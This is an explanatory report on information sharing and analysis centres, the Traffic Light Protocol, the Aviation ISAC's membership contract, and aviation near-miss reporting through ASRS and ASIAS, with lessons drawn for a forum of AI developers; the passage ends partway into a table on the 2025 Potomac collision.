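# Information sharing centres in aviation, health care and emergency services, and their lessons for a forum of AI developers

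## What information sharing centres are and how they arose

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is a body through which organisations in one critical sector, such as banking, aviation or health care, exchange warnings and analysis. Its members are often competitors. They send the centre traces of attacks, flaws they have found and accounts of what went wrong, and its staff study the material and warn the other members. The first centres opened in the United States in 1999. Most ISACs are nonprofits with a 24-hour warning service, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. ISACs are one type of information sharing and analysis organisation (ISAO), a wider class open to any group with a common interest.

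Scott Algeier, who directs the information technology sector's centre, describes a small example of the daily work in IT-ISAC's *Successes in Information Sharing*. A member company noticed a suspicious network address on its systems and sent it to the centre. Staff asked others whether they had seen it, and one partner found between six and ten attempts by the address to contact its network. The analysts then worked out that someone was using the address to exploit a known software flaw. After more work with members and partners, they suspected that a skilled, persistent group was scanning networks for machines that lacked the fix. They found more traces of the campaign and sent the full set to members and partners, who could then search their own records for them.

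Algeier's case is a fair illustration of how information sharing works, but it is weak evidence that sharing helps. He picked it from the archive as a success, and he does not report whether anyone stopped a break-in because of the warning. He also gives no date and names no company.

Sharing information about attacks is worthwhile because attackers reuse their methods. Health-ISAC, the health sector's centre, argues in *Information Sharing Best Practices* (2023) that when an organisation is attacked, the attackers have likely tried the same method on others before and will use it on others again.

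### From one directive to many centres

The idea dates from May 1998, when President Bill Clinton signed *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63*, or PDD-63. Computers now linked power, water, banking and telecommunications, which had once been largely separate, and Clinton worried that an enemy could hurt the country by attacking these systems. He wanted their owners to cooperate voluntarily with government, with regulation only where the market failed badly. For each sector, a federal department was to appoint a senior official, who would find a counterpart in industry. The two would help write a plan to find and remove the sector's weak points, and to detect attacks and recover from them.

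Later accounts tend to treat the centres as part of that plan. McCarthy, Harnett and colleagues (2014), in *Assessment of the Information Sharing and Analysis Center Model*, a study for the US transport department, write that the government used PDD-63 to ask each sector for a sharing organisation that would carry out those planning tasks. The directive's passage on sharing, however, describes a single private-sector centre that would act as a clearinghouse within and among the sectors, and it leaves the design to industry. The National Council of ISACs says the request to each sector came after the directive was signed, which fits the text better.

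Industry ended up with a centre for each sector, though some sectors used an existing one. In telecommunications, a presidential advisory committee, NSTAC, concluded in 1999 that an existing coordinating centre already did the work. NSTAC's *Telecommunications Information Sharing and Analysis Center* records that this centre began operating as the sector's ISAC in March 2000. By 2014 the financial sector's centre had more than 4,600 members. McCarthy and colleagues judge the success of the centres by how long they have lasted and by the founding of new ones. A centre's survival suggests that its members find it worth keeping, but does not measure how many attacks its warnings stopped.

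Two features of the 1998 design still matter. First, Clinton's officials suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, as a model. Under this model, a centre would have strong technical staff who collect baseline statistics and keep a library of past cases, but no power to regulate or prosecute. Second, the White House anticipated problems with sharing and ordered studies of them. These were to cover the liability that companies might incur by sharing, which Congress took up in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015; how to circulate threat information securely while keeping it from people who would misuse it; and how to protect details that seem harmless individually but would be unwise to disclose together.

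Organising centres by sector left out groups that did not fit one. In February 2015 President Barack Obama signed *Executive Order 13691* (2015), which told the Secretary of Homeland Security to encourage information sharing and analysis organisations (ISAOs). An ISAO could form around a sector, sub-sector, region "or any other affinity", including in response to a single emerging threat. Its members could come from the public sector, the private sector or both, and it could operate for profit. The White House added in a fact sheet that a single company could qualify if it helped its customers or partners share information with each other.

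The term ISAO predates Obama, who took its definition from the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. According to CIAS, a cybersecurity centre at the University of Texas at San Antonio, an ISAO is any entity or collaboration that public or private organisations create or employ for three purposes. The first is to gather and analyse critical cyber and related information to understand security problems. The second is to communicate that information to help prevent, detect or recover from attacks and failures. The third is to share it voluntarily with members, governments and others who can help.

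Every ISAC is therefore an ISAO, but an ISAO is an ISAC only if it serves a critical infrastructure sector. In practice, people use the terms more loosely. McCarthy and colleagues call ISACs "self-defined entities" and describe a retail ISAC in formation, although retail was not among the 16 sectors that the US government classed as critical. CIAS accepts that people now use the names interchangeably.

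The wider term is attractive for AI developers because they could form an ISAO without anyone first declaring AI a critical sector. But the definition concerns the security of cyber systems, and a warning that a model can help someone design a pathogen would fit it poorly.

Obama's order also provided for an ISAO Standards Organization to write voluntary guidelines on contracts, procedures, technology and privacy. The Department of Homeland Security chose a team led by the university for this role in October 2015. According to CIAS, the organisation has published 13 guideline documents since September 2016.

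### What happens to a report

Under PDD-63, the centre's functions were to gather, analyse, "sanitize" and distribute information. According to McCarthy and colleagues, a centre receives a report from a member or another trusted source and verifies it. Most centres then remove the source's identity before alerting members.

Verification takes skill and can matter more than speed. During the Petya outbreak of 2017, security firms and researchers circulated file fingerprints and addresses that belonged to different malicious software. Engineers from the health sector's centre examined samples from the companies hit and traced the infection to an accounting program that Ukraine required, as they recount in NH-ISAC's *It's not who's first…it's who puts the industry first*. A hospital that had followed the early public advice would have defended against the wrong software.

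Removing identities from reports helps protect the member that came forward, but the anonymity does not extend to information that a company has a legal duty to share. A rival may also be able to guess the source from the product, the date or the kind of flaw if the sector has only a handful of members, whereas an unnamed report among thousands of banks could have come from almost any of them.

A centre may send information only to the members it affects. In another of Algeier's cases, a member found login details stolen from an outside service, some of which belonged to employees of other members, and the centre notified only the companies concerned. According to FS-ISAC's *Incident Response*, the financial sector's centre opens chat channels to all members in a major incident and may open separate, closed channels for the firms directly hit. It shares a member's intelligence with government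 only if that member approves.

The centres share several kinds of information. An indicator is a technical trace of an attack that others can search for, such as a network address or a file fingerprint. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, whether or not anyone has. An incident account describes what attackers did and how, and a practice is a way to prevent or limit the damage.

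Indicators are the quickest to use. Anomali's *The Power of Active Collaboration in ISACs, ISAOs and Security Interest Groups* (2018) describes how a bank blocked a fraudulent payment email and posted the technical details for the other members of its centre. Within minutes, a second member searched its own logs and found the same email, which its filters had let through as harmless. Its staff recalled the message before the intended recipients saw it. Anomali sells the platform the members used and disguised their identities, so outsiders cannot check the story, but the steps are ordinary. Vulnerabilities take longer to act on because someone must first write a fix or find a workaround.

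### The Traffic Light Protocol

A member that shares sensitive information wants to control where it goes next. Members usually do this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels the sender uses to show how far a recipient may pass information on. According to SecurityWeek's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 Brings Wording Improvements, Label Changes*, a British government centre for infrastructure security created it in 1999. An association of people who handle computer emergencies, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), now maintains the protocol and released version 2.0 in August 2022. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines four labels, one of which has a stricter form.

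| Label | Who may see the information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | The individual recipients and nobody else | Six people hear a warning in a meeting. None of them may repeat it to colleagues who were absent. |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | An airline's security team may brief the colleagues who help it defend the airline, but not the parent company. |
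| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need to know | The team may also warn a subsidiary whose networks it protects. |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, though not through public channels | A hospital may tell other hospitals, but may not post the warning on its website. |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A company may publish the warning. |

"Clients" here means only people or bodies that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient. Version 2.0 introduced AMBER+STRICT, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) notes that many in the industry had already been adding the same restriction by hand.

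CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains how to handle difficult cases. A recipient who passes AMBER material to a client should mark the copy AMBER+STRICT. Otherwise the client could pass it to its own clients, who could do the same, and after a few steps AMBER would be no different from GREEN. The defaults allow wide sharing. Recipients may assume that GREEN covers the whole field of cyber defence if the sender doesn't name a community, and listeners may treat a remark as CLEAR if the speaker gives no label.

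Inside a sharing centre, managers and members follow different rules for passing on information. If a bank sends its ISAC a note marked AMBER, the centre's managers may give it to the members, but a member outside the management may not forward it to other members on its own initiative. Even managers need the sender's permission to share AMBER+STRICT material, and recipients may not pass on RED material at all. These rules are in some tension with the standard itself, because FIRST allows an "organization" to include all the members of a sharing body. On that reading, AMBER+STRICT material could still go to every member. A sender who wants a narrower limit should state it in words, which the protocol permits and recipients must respect.

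The TLP labels are a convention. CISA states that they are not legally binding and do not override legal duties, including those under freedom of information laws. A label is legally binding only where a contract makes it so, such as an agreement between sender and recipient or an organisation's membership rules. FS-ISAC, the financial centre, includes its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* in its Operating Rules, and they differ from the standard. They allow a member to show AMBER material to an outside service provider that is under a contractual duty of confidence, whereas CISA tells organisations to ask the sender before showing AMBER material to the companies that provide their cybersecurity services. Two bodies that exchange warnings therefore need to check whether they define each colour the same way.

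People read these labels, but many indicators go straight from one computer to another. Structured Threat Information Expression (STIX) is a common format for describing indicators and defensive measures, and Trusted Automated Exchange of Indicator Information (TAXII) is a companion standard for transmitting those descriptions. In Splunk's *IT-ISAC Members Automate and Simplify Intelligence Sharing with TruSTAR*, a vendor's interview with the centre, the IT-ISAC says members pull indicators directly into their own security tools. Automation makes the labels harder to change. CISA (2022) adopted version 2.0 for its staff that November but expected its automated exchange to stay on the old version until October 2024.

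### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Information sharing is continuous, goes in many directions, and is meant for learning and prevention. Incident reporting follows an event that meets a set definition. It goes one way, from the company to an authority, usually because a law or order requires it, and it lets the authority oversee what is happening. Incident response happens in real time, once someone has identified an incident. It is meant to contain the damage and recover, and the direction of information flow depends on the case.

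In the IT-ISAC case, Algeier describes only sharing. If the attackers had got into a member's network, that company's staff would have started responding at once, by disconnecting machines and perhaps calling in outside investigators. If a law covered the break-in, the company would also have had to report it to an authority by some deadline. It could still have sent the centre the attackers' new addresses within the hour. Sharing and response are not always separate in practice, since the financial sector's centre coordinates its sector's response and public messages as well as its warnings.

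The Frontier Model Forum thinks near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, should mostly be shared voluntarily, because many fall below any sensible threshold for a formal report. It also warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. The Forum's members have an interest in keeping such duties narrow, but the worry is reasonable, and PDD-63 proposed a centre without regulatory powers. The Forum's brief gives less attention to the opposite danger, that a company might tell its peers about a serious incident, feel that it has done its part, and not tell the authority.

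## The Aviation ISAC: sharing by membership contract

Airlines, airports and aircraft makers warn each other of attacks, mainly on computer systems, through the Aviation ISAC, a nonprofit in Annapolis, Maryland. Pilots and controllers report safety near misses through other channels, such as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Each ISAC member pays an annual fee and signs a contract that sets out who may see a report and what they may do with it. Competing AI developers could set up a similar centre without a new law.

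### Founding and growth

The Aviation ISAC was founded on 10 September 2014, according to its ten-year timeline. Before that, Boeing, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had set up a working group to exchange information on cyber risk, which ran on Boeing's computer systems for about three years. The centre's home page gives 2011 as the founding year, presumably because the working group began then. *Soaring Supporters*, the centre's 2024 brochure for security vendors, gives 2014.

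Airbus joined in 2015, after the centre had become a separate company. The timeline doesn't include a reason, but Airbus, as Boeing's rival, had good cause to stay out while the centre ran on Boeing's systems. AI developers would have the same cause to stay out of a forum if one of their rivals hosted the reports.

The centre had six members at the end of 2014, about as many as a forum of leading AI developers might start with. According to the timeline, it had 49 members in 2018, 78 in 2019 and 132 in 2024. Kirk (2018), in *Aviation Information Sharing and Analysis Center (A-ISAC) Overview*, counted 50 rather than 49, and the categories in the 2024 brochure add up to 150 rather than 132. The timeline's count for 2024 probably stops before the end of the year, because its entry refers to that year's summit as a future event. In late 2026 the home page gave a figure of more than 155.

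| Type of member | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines | 23 | 59 |
| Airports | 5 | 52 |
| Original equipment manufacturers, such as aircraft makers | 3 | 14 |
| In-flight entertainment and satellite communications | 3 | 7 |
| Service providers | 8 | 18 |
| Supply chain | 8 | not listed |
| Total | 50 | 150 |

Airports account for almost half of the growth. The centre has courted them by putting the head of Ottawa's airport on its board in September 2018 (AviationPros, *Aviation ISAC Names Ottawa Airport CEO to Board of Directors*, 2018) and by recruiting through their trade association. Many of the members are therefore not rivals. An airport in Denver loses nothing if Lufthansa learns how someone broke into the airport's baggage system. AI developers compete much more directly, so the centre's growth is only weak evidence that they would share as readily.

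### Who runs it, who pays and what the staff do

Member companies supply much of the board. The centre paid none of the 13 directors listed in its 2023 tax filing, according to ProPublica's *Aviation Information Sharing And Analysis Center Inc*. Recent chairs include Michael Simmons, then security chief of Southwest Airlines, and Deneen DeFiore, now security chief of United. Directors worked about two and a half hours a week for the centre in 2024, according to Grantable's *Aviation Information Sharing and Analysis Center Inc*. The full-time president, Jeffrey Troy, earned $355,008 that year.

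Under this arrangement, the rules are set by people whose own companies have information they want to keep private, which probably makes the rules easier for members to accept. It also leaves no board member responsible for representing passengers. The filings for 2019 to 2023 disclose business dealings between the centre and interested parties, a category that covers officers, their families and companies they control. ProPublica's summary does not describe the dealings, which may be routine.

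Members provide nearly all of the centre's funding. Its revenue rose from about $600,000 in 2015 to $5.06 million in 2024. In 2023 it earned 98.5% of its income from its services and received no donations. In 2021 it received no government grants, according to Intellispect's *Aviation Information Sharing And Analysis Center Inc*.

In 2014 an aviation company paid $50,000 a year for membership, while trade associations and other "aligned" bodies paid $10,000 for a more limited service. Not all 115 members can have been paying $50,000 in 2023, because that would have brought in $5.75 million and the centre's services brought in only $4.13 million. The centre says on its membership page that joining costs less than a third as much as hiring another security specialist.

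Security vendors are a smaller source of income. For $15,000 a year, a vendor gets the weekly memos and a place on a monthly call with more than 300 members, officials and experts. A member would be unwise to describe a recent break-in on that call. The centre holds more sensitive discussions in closed meetings, such as the members-only roundtables for security chiefs listed in Aviation ISAC's *Upcoming Events*.

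The centre had 16 employees in 2021. Its staff send urgent alerts and daily memos, analyse what members report, and help members deal with intrusions. They also run working groups and an annual exercise in which members practise responding to an attack. Members share the cost of commercial intelligence, for which the centre paid two suppliers, ZeroFox and Intel 471, about $209,000 in 2021. One employee, Nickelby Thane, works from Sydney to build membership in the Asia-Pacific region.

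Much of what members report is ordinary. Travel Weekly's *Cybersecurity group is on aviation's front lines against hackers* describes security teams that report fraudulent emails, or post unusual network traffic to find out whether anyone else has seen it. Asking other members is useful because a company often can't tell an attack from a fault using only its own records. Travel Weekly's source, who worked for Cyware, the company that supplies the sharing platform, said that members use it heavily. He had an interest in saying so and gave no figures.

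Aviation industry leaders broadly agree that they should not compete on security. ATC News' *Cybersecurity central to industry's digital transformation* (2026), which quotes an executive of IATA, the airlines' trade association, makes that argument but concedes that sharing is difficult in practice. The centre's 2014 contract does not require members to contribute a minimum amount, so a company could take the warnings and give nothing back. To encourage sharing, the centre has awarded championship belts to members since 2017. The first gold belt went to GE Aviation for sharing the most information.

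The Aviation ISAC offers little evidence that its information sharing works. Its membership page quotes an unnamed airline security chief who found a year of the centre's data more valuable than three years of data from paid sources. This testimonial is promotional, and the page includes no count of attacks that the centre's warnings stopped.

### What a member agrees to

The rules appear in Aviation ISAC's *A-ISAC Subscriber Agreement* of 2014, which the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, hosts on its website. The agreement is good evidence of how the founders designed the centre, but it is unclear how much of the text members still sign. The fees have evidently changed, and in 2018 the centre created a "Silver" membership, which the agreement does not mention. The agreement also incorporates separate operating rules, which the centre can change with 30 days' notice.

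The centre first checks the identity of the applicant company and of each person who will have access, with help from government if necessary. It then accepts or refuses the company at its sole discretion. A company that stops being eligible must tell the centre within five business days. A full member gets ten logins, so relatively few people at a large airline can read the reports directly.

The contract excludes classified information. This probably makes it easier for foreign companies to join and for employees without security clearances to read the warnings, but governments can't use the centre to pass on their most secret intelligence.

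The agreement makes the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) labels binding on everything members exchange. The aligned bodies receive only material labelled white or green, the two least restricted levels. They may pass it to their own members, so a trade association can warn hundreds of small companies that could not afford to join.

A full member may use what it receives to protect its own systems, staff and customers, and may share it within the company only with people who need to know. The company here includes subsidiaries, regional airlines that fly under contract, and outside contractors. Contractors must accept similar confidentiality duties, and the member is responsible for their breaches. Members may not sell the information or build it into a product. They must also try to avoid contacting an attacker's machines, presumably because doing so could reveal that the victims know about the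 attack.

The agreement has special rules for "attribution information", meaning details that identify a member or its programmes. This includes details that identify a company only in combination, such as the location of facilities and the number of staff. For example, a report might describe a break-in at an airline with 4,000 employees and a maintenance base in a named city. Neither detail names the airline, but anyone in the industry could probably identify it from the two together. Members must mark such information. The centre may show it to staff and contractors who need it, but must get the member's approval before sharing it with anyone else.

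AI developers would need an even broader definition, because the few companies in their forum could recognise each other from the size of a model or the type of safeguard.

The contract also lets the centre share members' reports with US federal departments, but the centre must remove anything that identifies the source unless the member agrees to be named. Other members may not attribute a report to the company that sent it.

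A member can leave with ten business days' notice and get back part of its fee. It must return or destroy the information it has received, as the centre directs, and prove the destruction if the centre asks. Its employees will remember what they read, so the duty of confidence lasts for another ten years, or longer for trade secrets. Ten years is ample for an attacker's network address, which soon goes out of date, but could be too short for a method of getting an AI model to help with a biological weapon.

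### Where the contract is weak

Clause 4(e) is hard to reconcile with these promises. It allows the centre or any member to give "any information from A-ISAC" to law enforcement or a government authority. They may do so under a subpoena or legal order, or whenever they consider it "reasonably appropriate". If a court or agency compels the disclosure, the centre or member must make reasonable efforts to warn the other party first, so that it can object. The clause requires no warning for voluntary disclosures.

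Suppose an airline reports a break-in through its booking software. The centre removes the airline's name and sends the report to members. A competitor decides that the regulator should know. Clause 4(e) lets the competitor hand over the report that day without telling the centre or the airline. The ban on attribution should stop the competitor from naming the airline, even if it has guessed which one it is. But the agreement does not specify whether that ban still applies when clause 4(e) permits the disclosure of "any information". The same doubt applies to the centre's own promise to send the US government only anonymous material.

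A good argument for a broad clause is that a member that learns of an imminent attack should be able to call the police without consulting a lawyer about its contract. This matters even more for AI developers, because a forum that stopped its members from telling the authorities about a catastrophic risk would be dangerous. A better clause would keep that freedom but require the member to notify the centre, afterwards if necessary, and to leave attribution information out of its report unless the authority needs it to prevent harm.

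The agreement is also inconsistent about the remedies for a breach. Clause 3(a) describes termination as "the sole remedy for violation of the terms of this Agreement". On its face, this means a member that leaked a competitor's report would risk only expulsion. But the same clause preserves every other right the parties have in "law, equity or contract", and clause 12 describes the remedies as cumulative rather than exclusive. Clause 7 limits the centre's liability to the fees a member has paid, but exempts breaches of confidentiality, which would make little sense if nobody could claim damages for them. Clause 14 sends disputes to confidential arbitration in Washington and allows either side to ask a court for an urgent order.

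Termination is therefore probably not the only remedy in practice, although the drafting gives a leaker's lawyers plenty of grounds to argue that it is. Clause 7 also excludes liability for negligent "disclosures", except where the agreement provides otherwise, so an arbitrator would have to decide whether the exemption for breaches of confidentiality overrides that exclusion.

A more basic problem is that members cannot enforce the agreement against each other. Each member's contract is with the centre, and clause 12 gives no rights to anyone else. If Delta leaked a report from United, United would have to persuade the centre to act or find some other legal ground for suing Delta. The centre would then be acting against a company that pays it fees and may have an employee on its board. It would also have to give the offender 30 days to remedy the breach, which would do little good after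 a leak. Expelling one airline out of 59 is awkward but possible. In a forum of five AI developers, expulsion would remove a fifth of the members and one of the main sources of warnings. Such a forum would do better to let members enforce the rules against each other, with penalties short of expulsion.

### EUROCONTROL and governments

The centre exchanges information with governments as well as companies. In October 2019 it signed a cooperation agreement with EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental body that supports air traffic management across 41 member states. EUROCONTROL's computer emergency response team, EATM-CERT, helps aviation organisations in those countries with cyber problems. According to the announcement in *EUROCONTROL and The Aviation Information Sharing and Analysis Center (A-ISAC) Enter Cooperative* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2019), the two bodies agreed to exchange indicators,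 attackers' methods, good practice and lessons from their work with their own members, all under TLP labels. They also planned joint exercises.

The arrangement lets each side reach organisations that the other does not serve, without merging their membership lists. The announcement describes intentions but gives no measure of how much they would exchange. The 2014 subscriber agreement predates the announcement, and its promise of anonymity mentions only the US government. A member worried about European officials would have to rely on the general rule that attribution information stays inside the centre.

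In the United States, a separate body, the Aviation Sector Coordinating Council, represents the industry in policy discussions with the FAA, the Transportation Security Administration and the cybersecurity agency CISA. Its January 2024 charter lists 11 member organisations and marks only the Aviation ISAC as non-voting. The charter reserves votes for companies that own or operate aviation infrastructure and for their associations.

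This separation is useful because a company may speak more freely to a centre that isn't also negotiating with the company's regulator. The separation is incomplete, since the Aviation ISAC's mission includes developing global standards and policies, but the centre reported no lobbying fees in its 2021 tax filing.

### The attacks of 2025

Three airlines confirmed cyber incidents in the summer of 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *From WestJet to Qantas* (2025). Canada's WestJet was first, on 13 June according to the security vendor SOCRadar. Hawaiian Airlines identified an incident on 23 June, according to its filing with the US financial regulator, reported by The Independent (2025). It kept its full flight schedule running, with help from the FAA on safety. Qantas confirmed a breach in early July, and SOCRadar puts the number of customers affected at about 5.7 million.

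Suspicion fell on Scattered Spider, a criminal group that steals data for extortion and often locks its victims' systems with ransomware. By the end of June the FBI had warned that the group was targeting airlines. An unnamed source who had worked on other attacks by the group told The Record that it was probably behind the Hawaiian and WestJet incidents. Qantas noted similarities with the group's methods.

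A sharing centre ought to be most useful against a series of attacks like this. The Hawaiian incident came ten days after WestJet's, and the Qantas breach became public about a week later. The centre's timeline lists all three airlines as having joined by 2018, but does not show whether they were still members in 2025. If WestJet had quickly described how the attackers got in, the other two could have checked for the same method.

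It is not publicly known whether that happened. The centre's visible contribution was a statement from Troy to CNN. Travel Market Report's *Cybercriminal Group Scattered Spider Is Targeting the Aviation Industry* quoted him as saying that members were "keenly alert" to attackers seeking money, and that attacks were also increasing in other parts of the industry. This is the centre's own description of its members, and it does not establish that anyone sent or used a warning. PhocusWire reported that the FBI asked victims to come forward early so that it could "share intelligence across the industry", which would overlap with the centre's work.

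The centre may well have helped members in private. Its 2014 agreement barred it from naming a member in publicity without written consent, and an airline has little reason to advertise that it needed a warning. This confidentiality makes it very hard for outsiders to judge the centre's value. AI developers could reduce the problem by publishing how many warnings their forum sends and how quickly members act on them, without identifying anyone.

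The attack on Collins Aerospace that September was a different kind of problem. Collins supplies MUSE, a system that airlines share at airports for check-in, baggage and boarding. The disruption began on Friday 19 September, and several major European airports had to process passengers by hand. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, confirmed on the Monday that ransomware was the cause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ransomware Hack Caused European Airport Delays, Canceled Flights* (2025). British police announced an arrest on the Wednesday. Collins was still restoring the software that day, and Berlin's airport was still struggling, according to Insurance Journal's *Collins Aerospace Working on Restoring Software for Airlines Hit by Cyberattack* (2025).

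Collins had joined the centre in 2016, but there is no public account of what the centre did during the attack. It certainly knew about the general danger. In *Cyber Landscape*, a talk at an ICAO seminar, Thane explained that reliance on outside service providers exposes aviation companies to breaches that start elsewhere. He also gave the centre's assessment that some attackers could probably cause "serious, but localized, disruption". That describes the Collins attack fairly well, but an airport could not have learned from such a general assessment that MUSE was about to fail.

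Once MUSE was down, a warning could still have helped other customers check their connections to Collins, but the airports already affected needed a way to work without MUSE. DeFiore, the former chair of the centre, makes a similar point in Help Net Security's *United Airlines CISO on building resilience when disruption is inevitable* (2026). She values information sharing because early awareness often matters more than perfect control. United also looks for suppliers whose failure would affect the whole system, and it assumes that some disruptions will start outside the company.

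## Near-miss reporting in aviation and health care

Aviation and health care have systems for reporting accidents and near misses, separate from the ISACs, which deal with attacks. An airline that reports an attack to the Aviation ISAC is usually the victim, but people who report near misses are often describing their own mistakes. If a pilot reports flying at the wrong altitude, for example, the regulator that most needs to know about it can also suspend the pilot's licence. These systems are relevant to AI developers because a developer that warns others about a failed safeguard will often be admitting that its own safeguard failed.

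### A pilot's report to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport after a misunderstanding between the pilot and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but there was no mechanism for passing the information to other airlines (NASA, 2021).

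The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. The agency soon concluded that people would report more if NASA, which does not license or punish pilots, received and processed the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976. The FAA provides most of the support, but NASA pays for the director, and NASA (2016) says this arrangement has helped protect the system's independence.

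Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, climbs too high and passes close to another aircraft. She describes what happened on a form and submits it to NASA, online or by mail to California. A strip at the top has her name and contact details.

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can tell an ordinary slip from a sign of a wider hazard. They also look for reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA does not keep confidential. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA refers evidence of a crime to the Justice Department and the FAA. It refers accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. NASA passes on the reporter's name in both cases, and it tells people not to use ASRS for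 such reports.

If the pilot's report reveals an urgent hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix it, but it cannot order anyone to act. In 2023, for example, it sent a notice about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the markings met the standard, but that it would enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA selected this case as an example of success, so it is weak evidence of how often alerts lead to repairs.

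Most reports do not lead to an alert. By the end of 2023, NASA had received about 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Analysts group reports of the same event and select some for detailed study. They may telephone the pilot to clarify her account. NASA then returns the identification strip to her without keeping a copy, deletes details that could identify her or anyone she named, and destroys the original report. If the report was selected for study, NASA adds the edited account to a public database, where other pilots, airlines and researchers can read it.

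The returned strip is now the only record connecting the pilot to her report. It also helps her if the FAA learns about the mistake in another way, perhaps from the other crew. The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. But the FAA may still act on evidence from elsewhere. It may record a violation, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

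- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacked the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she became aware of it or should have.

The waiver gives the pilot a reason to report quickly, before she knows whether anyone else noticed. It does not protect her if the aircraft crash. Air traffic controllers have a separate scheme.

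The FAA states that nobody has breached ASRS's confidentiality under NASA's management, although it is describing its own programme. People evidently trust the system enough to use it. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The number of voluntary reports depends partly on how willing people are to write them and how easily they can submit them, so the increase does not mean that flying became more dangerous. Airlines now send NASA electronic copies of reports from their own schemes.

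An AI forum could copy the independent recipient more easily than the anonymity, because NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands.

### ASIAS and the trusted third party

ASRS collects accounts from individuals. Airlines also hold recordings from their aircraft, and many run their own reporting schemes under the FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials decides whether to accept each report. Nobody can discipline an employee on the basis of an accepted report. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsification.

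These schemes depend on consistent rules. According to AIN's *DOT IG* (2009), the transport department's inspector general found that poor FAA guidance had allowed "inconsistent use and potential abuse" of ASAP. The auditors wanted the FAA to emphasise that the programme was not an amnesty.

In 2007 the FAA and the airlines began combining their information in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS). An airline would be reluctant to give a list of its unsafe flights to rivals or the FAA's enforcement staff. ASIAS therefore uses a trusted third party, a neutral operator that holds members' data and shows them only what the rules allow. The operator is the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that does research for the government.

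MITRE removes identifying details, combines the data and gives members the results through online dashboards. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), ASIAS draws on hundreds of thousands of reports from pilots and controllers, digital data from more than 32 million flights, and radar data from more than 120 million. ASIAS had more than 250 participants in 2024, including 45 airlines.

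An airline has full access to the recordings it collects. Through ASIAS, it can also compare its results with those of other carriers and request an analysis of the combined data, but it cannot see another carrier's individual flights. PSA Airlines, a regional carrier that flies for American Airlines, checked ASIAS every month but reported that newly submitted data took three to six months to appear on the dashboards.

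A joint FAA and industry board controls the use of the data, even in accident investigations. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may request information only in connection with specific US airline accidents. The board must approve each request and any publication of what the NTSB receives. These limits encourage airlines to contribute, but they prevent the NTSB from freely searching the protected data for signs of future accidents.

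Auditors found that ASIAS was better at collecting data than at using it. *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (Guzzetti, 2013) found that the programme captured confidential safety data from 95% of operations by large US airlines (AIN, 2019). But the audit also found that advanced capabilities and access for the FAA's own inspectors remained limited.

By September 2020, the programme had data from 41 airlines, which the FAA said accounted for 99% of air carrier operations. But a follow-up audit by the transport department's inspector general (DOT OIG) found that the FAA had no robust process for prioritising requests for analysis. Inspectors still lacked access to national trends that could have improved their oversight, and the FAA did not expect to fully integrate tools for predicting risks until 2025.

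### The 2025 collision near Washington

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and PSA Airlines Flight 5342 collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The helicopter was flying along Route 4, a published path beside the river, and the plane was approaching runway 33.

The two paths were far too close. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet above the eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal approach to that runway. The gap shrank if the helicopter flew further out over the river. Pilots and controllers were relying on crews to spot each other's aircraft and stay apart.

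After the crash, ASIAS analysts told the NTSB that commercial planes and helicopters had come close near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In each case they were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. That is about 13 encounters a day. Most were not near collisions, and some crews may have been safely keeping each other in sight.

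In 85 of these encounters, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The NTSB puts this at 0.004% of the 944,179 operations in the period, but its own counts give about 0.009%.

It is easy to mistake the 15,214 encounters for reports that pilots had filed. FlightGlobal, covering the announcement in March 2025, quoted a description of the source as "a voluntary safety reporting system". The final report explains that the counts came from radar data. Far fewer people had filed reports, although the warnings were spread across several systems:

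| Source | Evidence near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
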